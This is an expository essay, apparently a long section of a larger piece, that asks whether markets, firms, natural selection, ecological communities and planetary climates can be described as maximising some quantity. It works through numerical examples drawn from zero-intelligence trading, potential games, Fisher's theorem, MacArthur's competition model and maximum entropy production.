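Armen Alchian, another American economist, had made a similar argument in 1950. He imagined thousands of motorists leaving Chicago by roads they chose at random, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew which one could predict where the traffic would soon be, though no motorist had chosen that road for its petrol. If someone moved the petrol to another road, the motorists stranded there would set off again, and the pattern of traffic would change without anyone changing route.

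Alchian claimed less than Friedman. A firm survives if it makes a profit, and to do that it only has to do better than its actual competitors. If every bakery in a town wastes flour, the one that wastes least may do very well without maximising its profit.

In 1964 Sidney Winter examined the conditions under which selection would produce firms that maximise profit. Firms must keep the same decision-making habits, because a firm that made money by chance this year has no advantage next year. Profitable firms must also expand rather than just pay their profits out to their owners. But their expansion changes market prices, and their habits may not suit the new prices.

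Suppose some bakeries always stay open late, which costs each an extra £170 a night and sells another 100 loaves. When bread is £2 a loaf, each gains £30 a night. These bakeries expand, more bread comes on to the market, and the price falls to £1.60. Staying open late now loses £10 a night, but the bakeries that always do it are the ones that have grown. Selection may eventually favour bakeries that close early, unless the price has moved again by then. So selection gives most support to Friedman's hypothesis where conditions have been stable for a long time. To predict how firms will respond to a new tax, an observer needs evidence that their managers adjust.

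A firm also consists of people with their own aims. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, 2012) points out that a firm is not a unified actor, and that making it behave like one takes a good deal of organisation.

### Markets without maximisers

Some familiar features of markets don't depend on anyone maximising anything. In 1962 the economist Gary Becker considered consumers who choose at random from whatever they can afford. Suppose 1,000 shoppers have £12 each, and a loaf of bread and a piece of cheese both cost £1. Each shopper buys from 0 to 12 loaves, with every number equally likely, and spends the rest on cheese. On average they buy 6 loaves. If bread goes up to £2, they can afford at most 6 loaves and buy 3 on average, so demand falls as the price rises even though no shopper has thought about the price.

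The fall is partly because the shoppers are poorer in real terms. But even if each now gets £18, enough to buy the old average of 6 loaves and 6 pieces of cheese, they can buy from 0 to 9 loaves, and the average is still only 4.5.

An observer who saw only the totals could attribute them to a single shopper who maximises the number of loaves multiplied by the number of pieces of cheese. Such a shopper always spends half her money on bread and half on cheese, as the random shoppers do on average. The observer would correctly predict total sales at new prices, but the same explanation would fail for individual shoppers, whose receipts would often be inconsistent with any increasing utility function.

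In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) put random choice into a working market. Twelve traders took part in a double auction, in which buyers can raise the best bid and sellers can undercut the best asking price at any time, and a trade takes place when the two meet. Each buyer had a private value for each unit of an unnamed good and earned that value minus the price she paid. Each seller had a private cost and earned the price minus that cost. The market's efficiency was the traders' total earnings as a percentage of the maximum possible total.

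Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes markets in which the traders were either business students or computer programs that named random prices between 1 and 200 and neither remembered nor learned anything. Efficiency was close to 99 per cent with the students, and also with programs that were prevented from naming a price at which they would lose money. With programs that could name any price in the range, it was 90 per cent or less.

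Shyam Sunder found this by accident while teaching a course on program trading, according to *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022). His students wanted their trading programs to compete against one of his, so he and Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy. Its efficiency surprised them so much that they spent months looking for errors in their software. They found many, but none that changed the result.

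Suppose a seller has one unit that cost her nothing, a buyer values it at 100, and each names a random price between 0 and 100. The bid is at least as high as the asking price half the time, so a market that closed after one round would have an expected efficiency of 50 per cent. If they can keep trying, the chance that they trade rises to 75 per cent within two rounds and 99.9 per cent within ten.

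More buyers bring a different risk, that the unit will go to someone who values it less. Suppose one buyer values the unit at 100 and a large crowd of others each value it at 60. Everyone makes one sealed bid, chosen at random between 0 and their own valuation, and the highest bid wins. Because the crowd is large, its best bid will be almost 60. The buyer who values the unit at 100 bids less than that 60 per cent of the time, and each time 40 of the possible 100 is lost, so the average loss is 24. If the crowd valued the unit at 90, they would win 90 per cent of the time, but the loss would be only 10 each time, which averages 9. If they valued it at 10, the loss would be 90 but would happen only a tenth of the time, which again averages 9. The average loss is highest, at 25, when the crowd values the unit at 50.

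Expected efficiency therefore can't fall below 75 per cent in this auction. Sunder gives the same figure for a market that holds bidders to their bids and puts the highest bid first. He gives 81 per cent for a double auction that collects every bid and asking price before matching them. The rules balance a better price against the risk of losing the sale, even though no trader weighs the two.

### How much the random traders show

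In *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, Gjerstad and Shachat argue that economists have drawn the wrong lesson from these experiments. Gode and Sunder described the ban on losses as a budget constraint, which a market might impose on its members. But a market's organisers have no reason to stop a buyer from bringing more money than the good is worth to her, and they couldn't, because they don't know what it is worth to her. The ban is a rule about how traders themselves behave: they refuse any deal that would leave them worse off. Markets without the ban were much less efficient, so some self-interest seems to be necessary.

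This is correct, and Sunder now says much the same. He describes random choice within such limits as an extremely weak form of the pursuit of self-interest. The experiments still show that traders needn't look for the best available deal, or even a good one.

Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that prices in these markets converge. They found that the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random programs and 1.70 for human traders. The random programs' prices tend to settle towards the end of a period, as the range of possible trades narrows, but they scatter again when the next period begins. For programs that estimated the chance of an offer being accepted and chose the offer with the highest expected profit, the median was 1.74. Efficient trading and steady prices therefore need separate explanations, and steady prices seem to require traders who learn.

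The result is weaker when markets are connected. *Don't Let Your Robots Grow Up To Be Traders* reports that random programs trading in a series of linked markets were significantly less efficient than people typically are in comparable experiments. But Gode, Spear and Sunder (2004) found in *Convergence of Double Auctions to Pareto Optimal Allocations in the Edgeworth Box* that random traders exchanging two goods still reached an allocation where no further trade could benefit one trader without harming another.

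### What two competing firms maximise

In a double auction with many traders, it is reasonable to say that the market as a whole behaves as if it maximised the gains from trade. The claim is harder to defend when there are few sellers, as in the market with two owners of mineral springs that the French economist Augustin Cournot analysed in 1838.

Suppose two firms bottle water at no cost, and the price is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. If they produce q₁ and q₂, firm 1 makes a profit of q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ is (12 − q₂)/2. The same holds for firm 2 with q₁ and q₂ swapped. Both conditions hold when each firm produces 4. The price is then 4 and each firm makes a profit of 16, or 32 together.

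We can compare this with two things the market might be maximising. One is the firms' joint profit, Q(12 − Q). The other is welfare, 12Q − Q²/2, which is the total value of the water to its buyers less the cost of producing it.

| Total output | Price | Joint profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 36 | 54 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 64 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

Joint profit is highest at an output of 6 and welfare at 12, but the firms produce 8. They do maximise something, however. Consider the function

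P = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

Subtracting firm 1's profit from P leaves 12q₂ − q₂², which firm 1 can't affect. So when firm 1 changes its output, P changes by the same amount as firm 1's profit. The same is true of firm 2. If the firms start from zero output and take turns choosing their most profitable output, every move raises P.

| Output of firm 1 | Output of firm 2 | Joint profit | Welfare | P |
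|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 36 | 54 | 36 |
| 6 | 3 | 27 | 67.5 | 45 |
| 4.5 | 3 | 33.8 | 61.9 | 47.3 |
| 4.5 | 3.75 | 30.9 | 65 | 47.8 |
| 4 (in the limit) | 4 (in the limit) | 32 | 64 | 48 |

Joint profit and welfare go up and down along the way, while P rises steadily to its maximum of 48. Neither firm is trying to maximise P or needs to know about it.

Economists call a function like P a potential, and they call a situation that has one a potential game. Margaret Slade studied such functions in a 1994 article on what an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, maximises. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley published the general theory in 1996.

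A potential also correctly predicts some new cases. If a drought limits firm 1 to 3 units, P is highest when firm 2 produces 4.5, which is also firm 2's most profitable output. But the firms are not jointly trying to maximise P. Without the drought, if both cut their output to 3, P would fall to 45 but each firm's profit would rise from 16 to 18. They would sign a binding agreement to do this if they could.

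With 11 firms in this market, each would produce 1 unit, and welfare would be 71.5 out of a possible 72. Adding firms makes the claim that the market maximises welfare nearly true, although each firm still wants only its own profit. The claim would stop being true if bottling the water polluted a river, because no firm's costs would include the harm.

### The symmetry condition

Many markets have no potential. When the options are continuous and the profits vary smoothly, Monderer and Shapley's condition for two firms is

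∂²π₁/∂q₁∂q₂ = ∂²π₂/∂q₁∂q₂

where π₁ and π₂ are the two profits. This means that an extra unit from firm 2 must change firm 1's gain from producing more by the same amount as an extra unit from firm 1 changes firm 2's gain. In the example, both sides are −1.

Without this symmetry, no single function of the two outputs can match every gain and loss. Suppose firm 1 has the better-known brand, and each unit it sells lowers firm 2's price by 2 instead of 1. Starting from zero output, firm 1 produces 1 unit and gains 11. Firm 2 then produces 1 unit and gains 9. Firm 1 stops and loses 10, and then firm 2 stops and loses 11. Both are back at zero output, but the changes add up to −1. A function of the outputs would have returned to its original value, so its changes would add up to zero. With the original prices, the four changes are 11, 10, −10 and −11, which do add up to zero.

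In this case, counting firm 1's profit twice is a simple fix. Both sides of the equation are then −2, and the resulting function still rises whenever either firm raises its own profit.

In other cases, each firm maximises something but the market as a whole does not. Suppose a fashionable brand wants its packaging to look different from a cheap imitator's, and the imitator wants the two to look the same. If both are red, the brand changes to blue, the imitator follows, the brand goes back to red, and the imitator follows again. Every change benefits the firm that makes it, but after four changes both are red again, so no function of the two colours can rise with every change.

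### Efficiency and welfare weights

Economists often say that competitive markets are efficient in Vilfredo Pareto's sense, meaning that nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. They have proved this for economies in which everyone takes prices as given and there is a market for everything people care about. The second condition is demanding, because it requires a market even for an umbrella in Leeds next March if it rains. *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness*, a note on Shalizi's website, observes that people would have to keep track of an extraordinary number of prices, which would itself be costly.

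Even where the conditions hold, Pareto efficiency isn't a single objective. If Ann and Ben both like bread and have ten loaves between them, it is efficient to give all ten to Ann, all ten to Ben, or five to each. To pick one of these as the best, an observer has to decide how much each person's welfare counts.

In 1960 the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, for some choice of weights. Suppose Ann owns 12 loaves of bread and 6 pieces of cheese, and Ben owns 6 pieces of cheese. Each person's utility is the logarithm of their bread plus the logarithm of their cheese, so each spends half their wealth on bread and half on cheese. The two goods sell at the same price, and Ann's possessions are worth three times as much as Ben's. She ends up with 9 of each good and Ben with 3 of each. This outcome maximises the weighted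 sum of their utilities in which Ann's counts three times as much as Ben's.

But the weights come from the outcome they are supposed to explain. If a court takes 6 pieces of cheese from Ann and gives them to Ben, their possessions are worth the same, each ends up with 6 of each good, and the weights become equal. If the economy maximised a welfare function with fixed weights of 3 and 1, Ann would have ended up with 9 of each again. So the claim that the economy maximises some weighted sum means only that no mutually beneficial trades remain. If the observer fixes the weights in advance, the claim becomes a hypothesis about distribution, which is false in this example.

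The weights can also do harm if people take them as a judgement of what ought to happen. Some models of climate policy use Negishi weights so that large transfers from rich countries to poor ones don't come out as optimal simply because the poor would benefit more. Shalizi makes a related objection to markets themselves, which respond to people's needs only as far as those people can pay, so relying on a market is as much a choice of values as giving planners an objective function.

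### The planner's objective function

Shalizi's essay is about the reverse problem, in which a planner has to write down the objective function in advance. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich hoped to plan production by linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum subject to limits on resources. The planner therefore needs a weight for every product, to decide how many towels to give up for one more nappy. Kantorovich avoided this by fixing the proportions, such as three nappies to every towel, and maximising the output of the whole assortment, but Shalizi points out that someone still has to choose the proportions.

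Profit is not a sensible objective for the planner, as it is for a firm, because the planner also sets the prices and so decides what counts as profitable. Profits are also money, which is a claim on goods that other people produce. A firm can reasonably try to collect as many of these claims as possible, but it makes no sense for a whole economy to maximise its claims on itself.

A planner with a suitable objective function would still need to find the best plan. Under the best general guarantee Shalizi could find in 2012, the number of steps this takes grows roughly as the number of variables to the power of 3.5, so a problem 1,000 times as large takes about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union had around 12 million different products in 1983. Even if a computer could solve a problem with one variable per product in a second, it would need about a thousand years to plan each product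 for 1,000 locations. Faster computers reduce the time, and Shalizi wrote in a reply to critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), that the difficulties are ones of scale, not principle. Planning works when the data are good, the objective is clear and the problem is small enough.

Shalizi cites a result by Rob Axtell that trading in pairs can reach equilibrium prices much faster than any known central method. However, the equilibrium depends on the order in which people happen to trade, so two towns with the same people and the same goods could end up with different prices and different people better off. We would not expect this if both towns were solving the same optimisation problem, which is a reason to doubt the conclusion people sometimes draw that a market must be solving the planner's problem by a different method.

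### An economy is not a large consumer

Many economic models treat all the consumers in a country as one representative agent with a single utility function. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that total demand need not look like the choices of one large consumer, even if every consumer maximises utility.

Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu studied excess demand, which is how much more of each good people want at given prices than they already have. If everyone maximises utility and spends all their money, total excess demand changes continuously with prices and stays the same if all prices change in the same proportion. Its total value is also zero, because people must pay for whatever they want to buy by selling something else. The three economists proved that it has essentially no other general properties. Leaving aside prices close to zero, any pattern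 of excess demand with these properties could come from an economy of ordinary consumers who maximise utility.

A town of two people shows how this can happen. Ann owns 20 loaves and always eats two with each piece of cheese. Ben owns 20 pieces of cheese and always eats two with each loaf. They trade with the outside world at prices they can't influence.

| Prices | Ann buys | Ben buys | Town's total |
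|---|---|---|---|
| Bread 2, cheese 1 | 16 bread, 8 cheese | 5 bread, 10 cheese | 21 bread, 18 cheese |
| Bread 1, cheese 2 | 10 bread, 5 cheese | 8 bread, 16 cheese | 18 bread, 21 cheese |

Ann and Ben are each consistent, but each time the town spends 60, it could have spent 57 and bought the total it chose the other time. A single consumer who did this would fail the test of revealed preference, as the buyer of bread and cheese did earlier, so no increasing utility function fits the town. The town even consumes more bread when bread is expensive, because Ann is then richer and she prefers bread. Becker's random shoppers, whose incomes did not depend on the price of bread, together behaved more like one sensible consumer than these two maximisers do.

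The hypothesis that an economy behaves like one consumer can therefore fail even if every consumer maximises utility. It holds if everyone would spend an extra pound in the same way, because it then doesn't matter who has the money. Ann and Ben don't meet this condition, which the economist Terence Gorman described in 1953. The hypothesis may also be close enough to the truth if price changes leave the distribution of income much as it was.

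The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from totals alone, so it doesn't show that theories of whole economies are untestable. In 1996 Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that data on individual incomes, together with prices and total resources, can refute the claim that a group of utility maximisers is in equilibrium.

### Where the claims hold up

Experiments with price controls show how to test a claim about what a market does. Suppose the equilibrium price is 84 and the organisers ban prices above 90. In the standard theory of competition, the ban makes no difference because nobody needs to trade above 84. Ladley reports that it does in experiments with people. A simulation with random traders reproduced five of the seven effects found in earlier experiments. Random traders respond because the ban rules out the highest prices they might have named. But when the experimenters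 introduced a ban after a market of human traders had settled, it did not affect prices.

The standard theory seems to predict trading well once people have had time to learn about a market, while assuming random choice predicts the early trading better. In both cases, the claim that a double auction captures most of the gains from trade is a good explanation, because someone who changed the traders' costs could use it to predict which sellers would then make a sale. The claim depends on traders knowing what the good is worth to them, refusing to make a loss, and having enough rounds to find each other.

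The first of these conditions can fail when people buy things to resell them. In another type of experiment, traders exchange an asset that pays a dividend after each of a fixed number of periods, so its remaining value falls over time. Ladley says traders typically pay more than this value in the early periods, until the price crashes below it near the end.

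## Natural selection and ecosystems

In 1864 the English philosopher Herbert Spencer summed up Darwin's theory as the survival of the fittest. Opponents have long objected that the phrase is empty. If the fittest animals are by definition the ones that leave the most offspring, it means only that the animals that leave the most offspring leave the most offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* points out that biologists have often invited this objection. C. H. Waddington, for instance, wrote in 1968 that the fittest individuals are those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation".

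In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty answered that fitness is a propensity. An organism's fitness is the number of offspring we should expect it to leave, given its physical traits and surroundings. It can have that fitness without leaving that many offspring, just as a glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it. If lightning kills one of two identical mice and the other has ten young, the two were equally fit, and the difference in offspring is due to chance.

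*Fitness as a Function* objects that a propensity at best points to an explanation. Saying that a lump of sugar dissolved because it was soluble explains little, and so does saying that dark mice spread over a lava field because they were fitter. We learn more from hearing that hawks can see pale fur against dark rock, because we can then predict that pale mice will do better on sand, which we couldn't have learned by counting mice on the lava.

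We also need this kind of knowledge to interpret the counts. Suppose dark and pale mice have been leaving offspring in a ratio of 7 to 3, and one year the ratio is 5 to 5. Either the dark mice had bad luck that year, or they were never fitter and had good luck before. More counts from earlier years don't show which explanation is right, because luck could have affected those too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that biologists need some way to assess fitness without counting offspring, such as evidence about what hawks can see.

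It is also hard to say which expected number should count as fitness. In an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, one organism has 2 offspring every year, while another has 1 in odd years and 3 in even years. Both types average 2 a year. But if each parent dies after breeding and its offspring do the same, after ten years the first has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 descendants and the second has 3⁵ = 243. Charles Pence and Grant Ramsey therefore defined fitness by long-run growth, averaged over all the lines of descent an organism might have. This gives 2 for the first type and √3, or about 1.73, for the second.

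"The fittest survive" is still close to a definition. Elliott Sober accepts that the general principle may be a necessary truth, though he thinks it can still be part of causal explanations. But particular hypotheses can be false, such as the hypothesis that dark fur raises a mouse's expected number of offspring on lava.

### Fisher's theorem

If natural selection favours fitter types, it seems that the average fitness of a population must rise. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher appeared to prove this with his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which states that the rate of increase in fitness of any organism at any time equals its genetic variance in fitness at that time. Variance measures spread and can't be negative, so fitness apparently can't fall. Fisher compared the result to the second law of thermodynamics.

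However, average fitness can fall. Ewens (1989), in *An interpretation and proof of the fundamental theorem of natural selection*, notes that the theorem runs into difficulties when several genes are involved if it describes the total change in average fitness. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, had argued that Fisher meant only the part of the total that comes from changes in how common each gene is, with each gene's average effect on fitness held at its present value. Fisher counted everything else, including the effects of genes on one another, as a change in the environment.

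The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose microbes meet in random pairs to play it, and a microbe's payoff is the number of offspring it leaves. Two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Offspring behave like their parents.

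| Share of cooperators | Average for a cooperator | Average for a defector | Average for the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Half | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 |
| Almost none | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Defectors always leave more offspring than cooperators, so selection takes the population down the table, and average fitness falls from 3 to 1.

When half the microbes are cooperators and half are defectors, cooperators leave 1.5 offspring each and defectors leave 3, so only a third of the next generation are cooperators. If both types kept leaving the same numbers, the average would rise from 2.25 to ⅓ × 1.5 + ⅔ × 3 = 2.5. Fisher's theorem describes this rise of 0.25. Ewens and Lessard (2015), in *On the interpretation and relevance of the Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, state that when generations are separate, the change equals the additive genetic variance in fitness (the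 part due to the separate average effects of genes) divided by average fitness. Here each type is 0.75 away from the average of 2.25, so the variance is 0.5625, and dividing by 2.25 gives 0.25.

But the microbes now have worse partners. Cooperators leave 1 offspring on average and defectors leave 2.33, so the true average is 1.89. Average fitness has fallen by 0.36, because the loss of 0.61 from worse partners outweighs the gain of 0.25.

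As Price put it, selection always improves a species for "the conditions that existed an instant earlier". He thought average fitness was about as likely to fall as to rise. Fisher had little interest in the total change in average fitness, because a species whose average growth rate stayed far from zero would either die out or overrun the Earth. But Price was disappointed that Fisher's theorem didn't measure fitness by a fixed standard.

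In *Could markets be called optimization proccesses?*, one commenter wrote that Fisher had proved that if the environment doesn't change, average fitness can only increase. Another compared a population to someone climbing a mountain that is sinking into the sea. In the microbes' case, adaptation itself changes the environment in ways that lower their fitness. Birch (2015), in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, uses this point to argue that Fisher's quantity is not the change due to natural selection, because selection also causes some of the change it leaves out. Samir Okasha had suggested calling the quantity the change due to selection in a constant environment. Birch replies that where genes affect one another's success, selection can't act without changing that environment, so the suggestion only restates the theorem's limits.

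The theorem can still form part of a forecast. Grafen's *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* adds terms for a deteriorating environment, crowding and new mutations to obtain the total change in average fitness. Predicting whether average fitness will rise requires estimating those terms as well as the variance.

Fitness can also fall in real populations. In 1999, Paul Turner and Lin Chao reported that a virus grown with many viruses in each host cell had evolved to exploit the others in its cell. The evolved type did very well when it was rare among viruses of the ancestral type, but a population made up entirely of the evolved type grew less well than the ancestral population had.

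### Organisms as maximisers

A defector in a population of defectors leaves 1 offspring, and would leave none if it cooperated. It is therefore doing the best it can, given what the others do, even though the population's average fitness is at its lowest. Birch separates the question population geneticists usually ask, whether average fitness goes up, from the one people who study animal behaviour ask, whether each animal acts as if it were trying to maximise its own fitness.

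Selection can also maximise a population's average survival while leaving most individuals without the best available combination of genes. In some regions with malaria, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene survive better than people with none because it protects them against malaria, while people with two copies have a serious disease. Suppose the chance of surviving to have children is 80 per cent with no copies, 100 per cent with one and 0 with two. If people have children with partners at random, the gene settles at one-sixth of all copies. Then, of every 36 newborns, 25 have no copies, 10 have one and 1 has two. Average survival is about 83 per cent, the highest that any frequency of the gene could give, but selection does not reduce the share of newborns, 26 in 36, who lack the best combination.

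The Oxford biologist Alan Grafen has tried to give the individual version a mathematical basis in his Formal Darwinism project. He proved four links between the equations for gene frequencies and the mathematics economists use for rational choice. First, if every individual is doing the best it can within the range of feasible options, there are no differences for selection to act on, and no feasible alternative would spread. Second, if all do equally badly, there are still no differences for selection to act on, but a better alternative would spread if it appeared. Third, if some do better than others, the change in each gene's frequency depends on how closely having that gene is associated with doing well. Fourth, if there are no differences for selection to act on and no feasible alternative would spread, every individual is doing the best it can.

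Grafen's proofs assume that there is no mutation, that genes pass fairly to offspring, and that all individuals face the same problems. In 2002 he also assumed that an animal's success doesn't depend on what others do. In 2006 he allowed for social behaviour by replacing an animal's number of offspring with its inclusive fitness, which also counts the animal's effects on relatives' offspring, weighted by how closely related the relatives are. He did not extend the proofs to cases like the microbes, where the value of a strategy depends on how common it is.

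Okasha and Cédric Paternotte pointed out that Grafen's test for whether there is scope for selection refers to possible genes as well as real ones. In the sickle-cell case, a gene that protected everyone who carried it would spread, so by Grafen's test there is still scope for selection. But such a gene need not exist, and the frequencies of the real genes do not change.

Birch argues that the links therefore don't show that populations settle where individuals do their best. The sickle-cell population settles even though most people in it lack the best constitution. Conversely, if everyone had exactly one copy of the gene, everyone would have the best constitution and there would be no scope for selection. But a quarter of their children would have no copies and another quarter two, so average survival would fall from 100 to 70 per cent in a generation.

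A defender could answer that some mutation will eventually provide the protection without the disease. Peter Hammerstein made a similar argument in 1996 when he compared an evolving population to a streetcar, which may make many stops before it reaches the end of the line. Grafen's proofs don't support this answer, because they exclude mutation. The answer also depends on empirical facts, such as whether the environment stays the same for long enough.

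Birch recommends looking for maximisation principles that hold under stated conditions, then showing that those conditions held when a particular trait evolved. This seems the right way to use the idea. For example, Christopher Perrins added chicks to swifts' nests to test the hypothesis that swifts raise as many young as they can. The test could have refuted the hypothesis but didn't, and the hypothesis didn't require every trait of every organism to be the best available.

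### Species that compete for food

An ecosystem does not compete within a population of other ecosystems, so it is less obvious why it should maximise anything. In 1969, however, the American ecologist Robert MacArthur found a function that competition between species in a community minimises.

Suppose an island has small, medium and large seeds. One species of finch eats small and medium seeds, and another eats medium and large ones. Without finches there would be 100 units of each kind. Every thousand finches reduce each kind they eat by 10 units, and the seeds adjust quickly. A thousand finches collect a tenth of the remaining seeds of each kind they eat, and need 8 units to keep their numbers steady. If there are N₁ thousand of the first species and N₂ thousand of the second, the first species faces 100 − 10N₁ units of small seeds and 100 − 10N₁ − 10N₂ of medium ones. Its surplus is a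 tenth of the total minus 8:

12 − 2N₁ − N₂

The second species has a surplus of 12 − N₁ − 2N₂. Each species grows when its surplus is positive and shrinks when it is negative, at a rate proportional to the surplus. Now consider the function

F = 12(N₁ + N₂) − N₁² − N₂² − N₁N₂

The slope of F with respect to N₁ is the first species' surplus, and its slope with respect to N₂ is the second's. So F rises whenever either species grows or shrinks, until both surpluses are zero at 4,000 finches of each species. This is the same potential function as in the example of the two water bottlers, and it exists for the same reason, which is that an extra finch of either species reduces the other's surplus by the same amount. The effects are equal because the two species compete only through medium seeds and take them at the same rate.

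F has a single peak, so the island should end up with the same finches whichever species arrives first. Someone could predict the outcome from the birds' diets alone, before either species had arrived. MacArthur reversed the sign of F and described it as something that communities minimise. He had a natural interpretation of it for one special case, but not for some of the related models he studied.

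Marsland, Cui and Mehta (2019), in *The Minimum Environmental Perturbation Principle*, give a more general interpretation based on the seeds instead of the birds. Of all the environmental states in which no species could increase, the community settles in the one closest to what the environment would be without the species. For the finches, the distance is the sum of the squared shortfalls from 100, divided by 200.

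| Small seeds | Medium seeds | Large seeds | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 80 | 54 |
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 48 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | 54 |

In each row, both species would collect exactly 8 units per thousand birds. The middle row has the smallest distance and shows what 4,000 finches of each species leave behind.

The finches breed whenever they can, so "minimum perturbation" does not mean that communities limit their effect on their surroundings. The principle also implies that the perturbation increases as new species settle. If only the first species lived on the island, it would leave 40 units of small seeds, 40 of medium and 100 of large, at a distance of 36. The second species could collect 14 units per thousand birds there, so it would move in and raise the distance to 48.

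The principle applies directly whenever the species' effects on each other are symmetric under some measure of abundance, such as weight instead of head count. Marsland and colleagues show how to check this with data from Karl Otto Rothhaupt's experiments in the 1980s, in which two species of microscopic animals called rotifers competed for two kinds of algae.

Many real communities are not symmetric. One species of bacterium may release waste that feeds another and get nothing back. Marsland and colleagues can still describe the outcome as a minimum if they treat the waste as part of the environment's supply of food. But the amount of waste depends on how many bacteria there are in the end, so the exact function, like Negishi's weights for Ann and Ben, is known only once the problem has been solved. The method is still useful for calculation, because a computer can guess the amount of waste,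 find the minimum, correct the guess and repeat.

With three species, asymmetry can prevent a community from settling, as Robert May and Warren Leonard showed in 1975. Suppose species A, B and C would each grow to a density of 1 if alone, and a rare newcomer grows at a rate of 1 minus the harm from the resident. A does a harm of 2 to B and 0.5 to C, B does 2 to C and 0.5 to A, and C does 2 to A and 0.5 to B.

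When only A is present, a few B would decline at a rate of 1, but a few C would grow at a rate of 0.5. As C becomes common, it drives A down, because it harms A by 2. B then replaces C, and A replaces B. The cycle repeats forever, with each species dominating for longer than the one before. No score could rise at every replacement, as with the fashionable brand and its imitator.

The product of the three species' shares of the total still always falls in this model, unless the species start out exactly equal. It tends to zero because the community becomes more and more lopsided. Like the other Lyapunov functions that observers can construct, it is not much of a goal, and it doesn't show which species will take over next.

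### Maximum power

Some scientists have proposed objectives for whole ecosystems that don't depend on such details. In 1922 the American mathematician Alfred Lotka argued that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through living things, as long as some energy is unused. An organism that can use this energy will multiply. He thought that where energy is scarce, selection would favour organisms that use it efficiently.

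In 1955, Howard Odum and Richard Pinkerton made the idea more precise by proposing that natural systems run at the efficiency that gives the most power, which is usually well below the highest efficiency possible. For example, a 12-volt battery with an internal resistance of 1 ohm delivers 90 per cent of the energy to a 9-ohm load, but at only 13 watts. With a 1-ohm load, half the energy is lost inside the battery, but the load gets 36 watts, the maximum possible for this battery.

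The battery calculation gives a prediction for any load, but the prediction for an ecosystem is less definite. Plants store only a small percentage of the sunlight that reaches them. A supporter of the maximum power principle can say that this is the most they can manage within their constraints, but if he infers those constraints from what plants do, the principle can't fail. In 2008, John DeLong used a better test. He compared the principle with published competition experiments between pairs of species and reported that it predicted the outcomes. The experimenters had not designed their work around the principle, so these count as unseen cases.

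The finch example suggests why the principle won't hold everywhere. With 4,000 birds of each species, the finches collect 64 units of seeds in total, but about 3,300 of each would collect nearly 67, because more seeds would remain. If the birds became more efficient and needed only 6.5 units per thousand birds, there would be 4,500 of each and the total harvest would fall to 58.5 units. Competition favours the more efficient birds even though less energy flows through their populations.

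The biologist Leigh Van Valen went further than Lotka and defined fitness itself as control of energy, partly so that the concept could apply to whole communities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this definition has difficulty explaining increases in efficiency. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard prefers to measure fitness by how long a lineage is likely to persist, and treats reproduction and control of energy as two ways for it to last longer.

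### Maximum entropy production

In 1975 the Australian physicist Garth Paltridge applied a related idea to the climate. Air and sea carry heat from the tropics towards the poles, and this flow from hot to cold produces entropy. His model divided the Earth into bands of latitude and had more unknowns than equations. When he chose the solution in which the flow of heat produced entropy fastest, the model gave temperatures, cloud cover and heat flows close to the real ones.

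A simpler planet has two regions. With no heat flowing between them, the warm region would be at 310 kelvin and the cold one at 250. In this model, each 2 watts per square metre of heat flow cools the warm region by one degree and warms the cold one by one degree. The rate of entropy production is the flow multiplied by the difference between 1/T for the cold region and 1/T for the warm one, where T is each region's temperature after the flow has changed it.

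| Heat flow (watts per square metre) | Warm region | Cold region | Entropy production (milliwatts per square metre per kelvin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 310 | 250 | 0 |
| 15 | 302.5 | 257.5 | 8.7 |
| 30 | 295 | 265 | 11.5 |
| 45 | 287.5 | 272.5 | 8.6 |
| 60 | 280 | 280 | 0 |

Entropy production is zero when no heat flows and when so much flows that the temperatures become equal. It peaks at a flow of about 30 watts, so the hypothesis predicts a temperature difference of about 30 degrees. The second law alone allows any flow in the table.

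Paltridge's match with the Earth is weak evidence by itself, because he knew the Earth's climate when he chose what to maximise, and he later wrote that he had stumbled on the principle. Mars and Saturn's moon Titan provide a better test. In 2001 Ralph Lorenz and colleagues applied the rule to both and got temperature differences close to the measured ones. The measurements already existed, but nobody had used them to devise the rule.

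Surprisingly, the rule does not depend on how a planet moves heat. The table leaves out how fast the planet rotates and how thick its air is, although both affect the winds. Richard Goody re-examined the planetary evidence in 2007 and concluded that it did not show that atmospheres maximise entropy production free of such constraints. He left open the possibility that they maximise it within those constraints. In 2010, Tim Jupp and Peter Cox added simple winds to a two-region model. They found that the constraint made no difference for Earth, Mars or Titan, but might matter for some planets around other stars. Those planets could therefore show whether the simple rule works only because it has been tested on easy cases.

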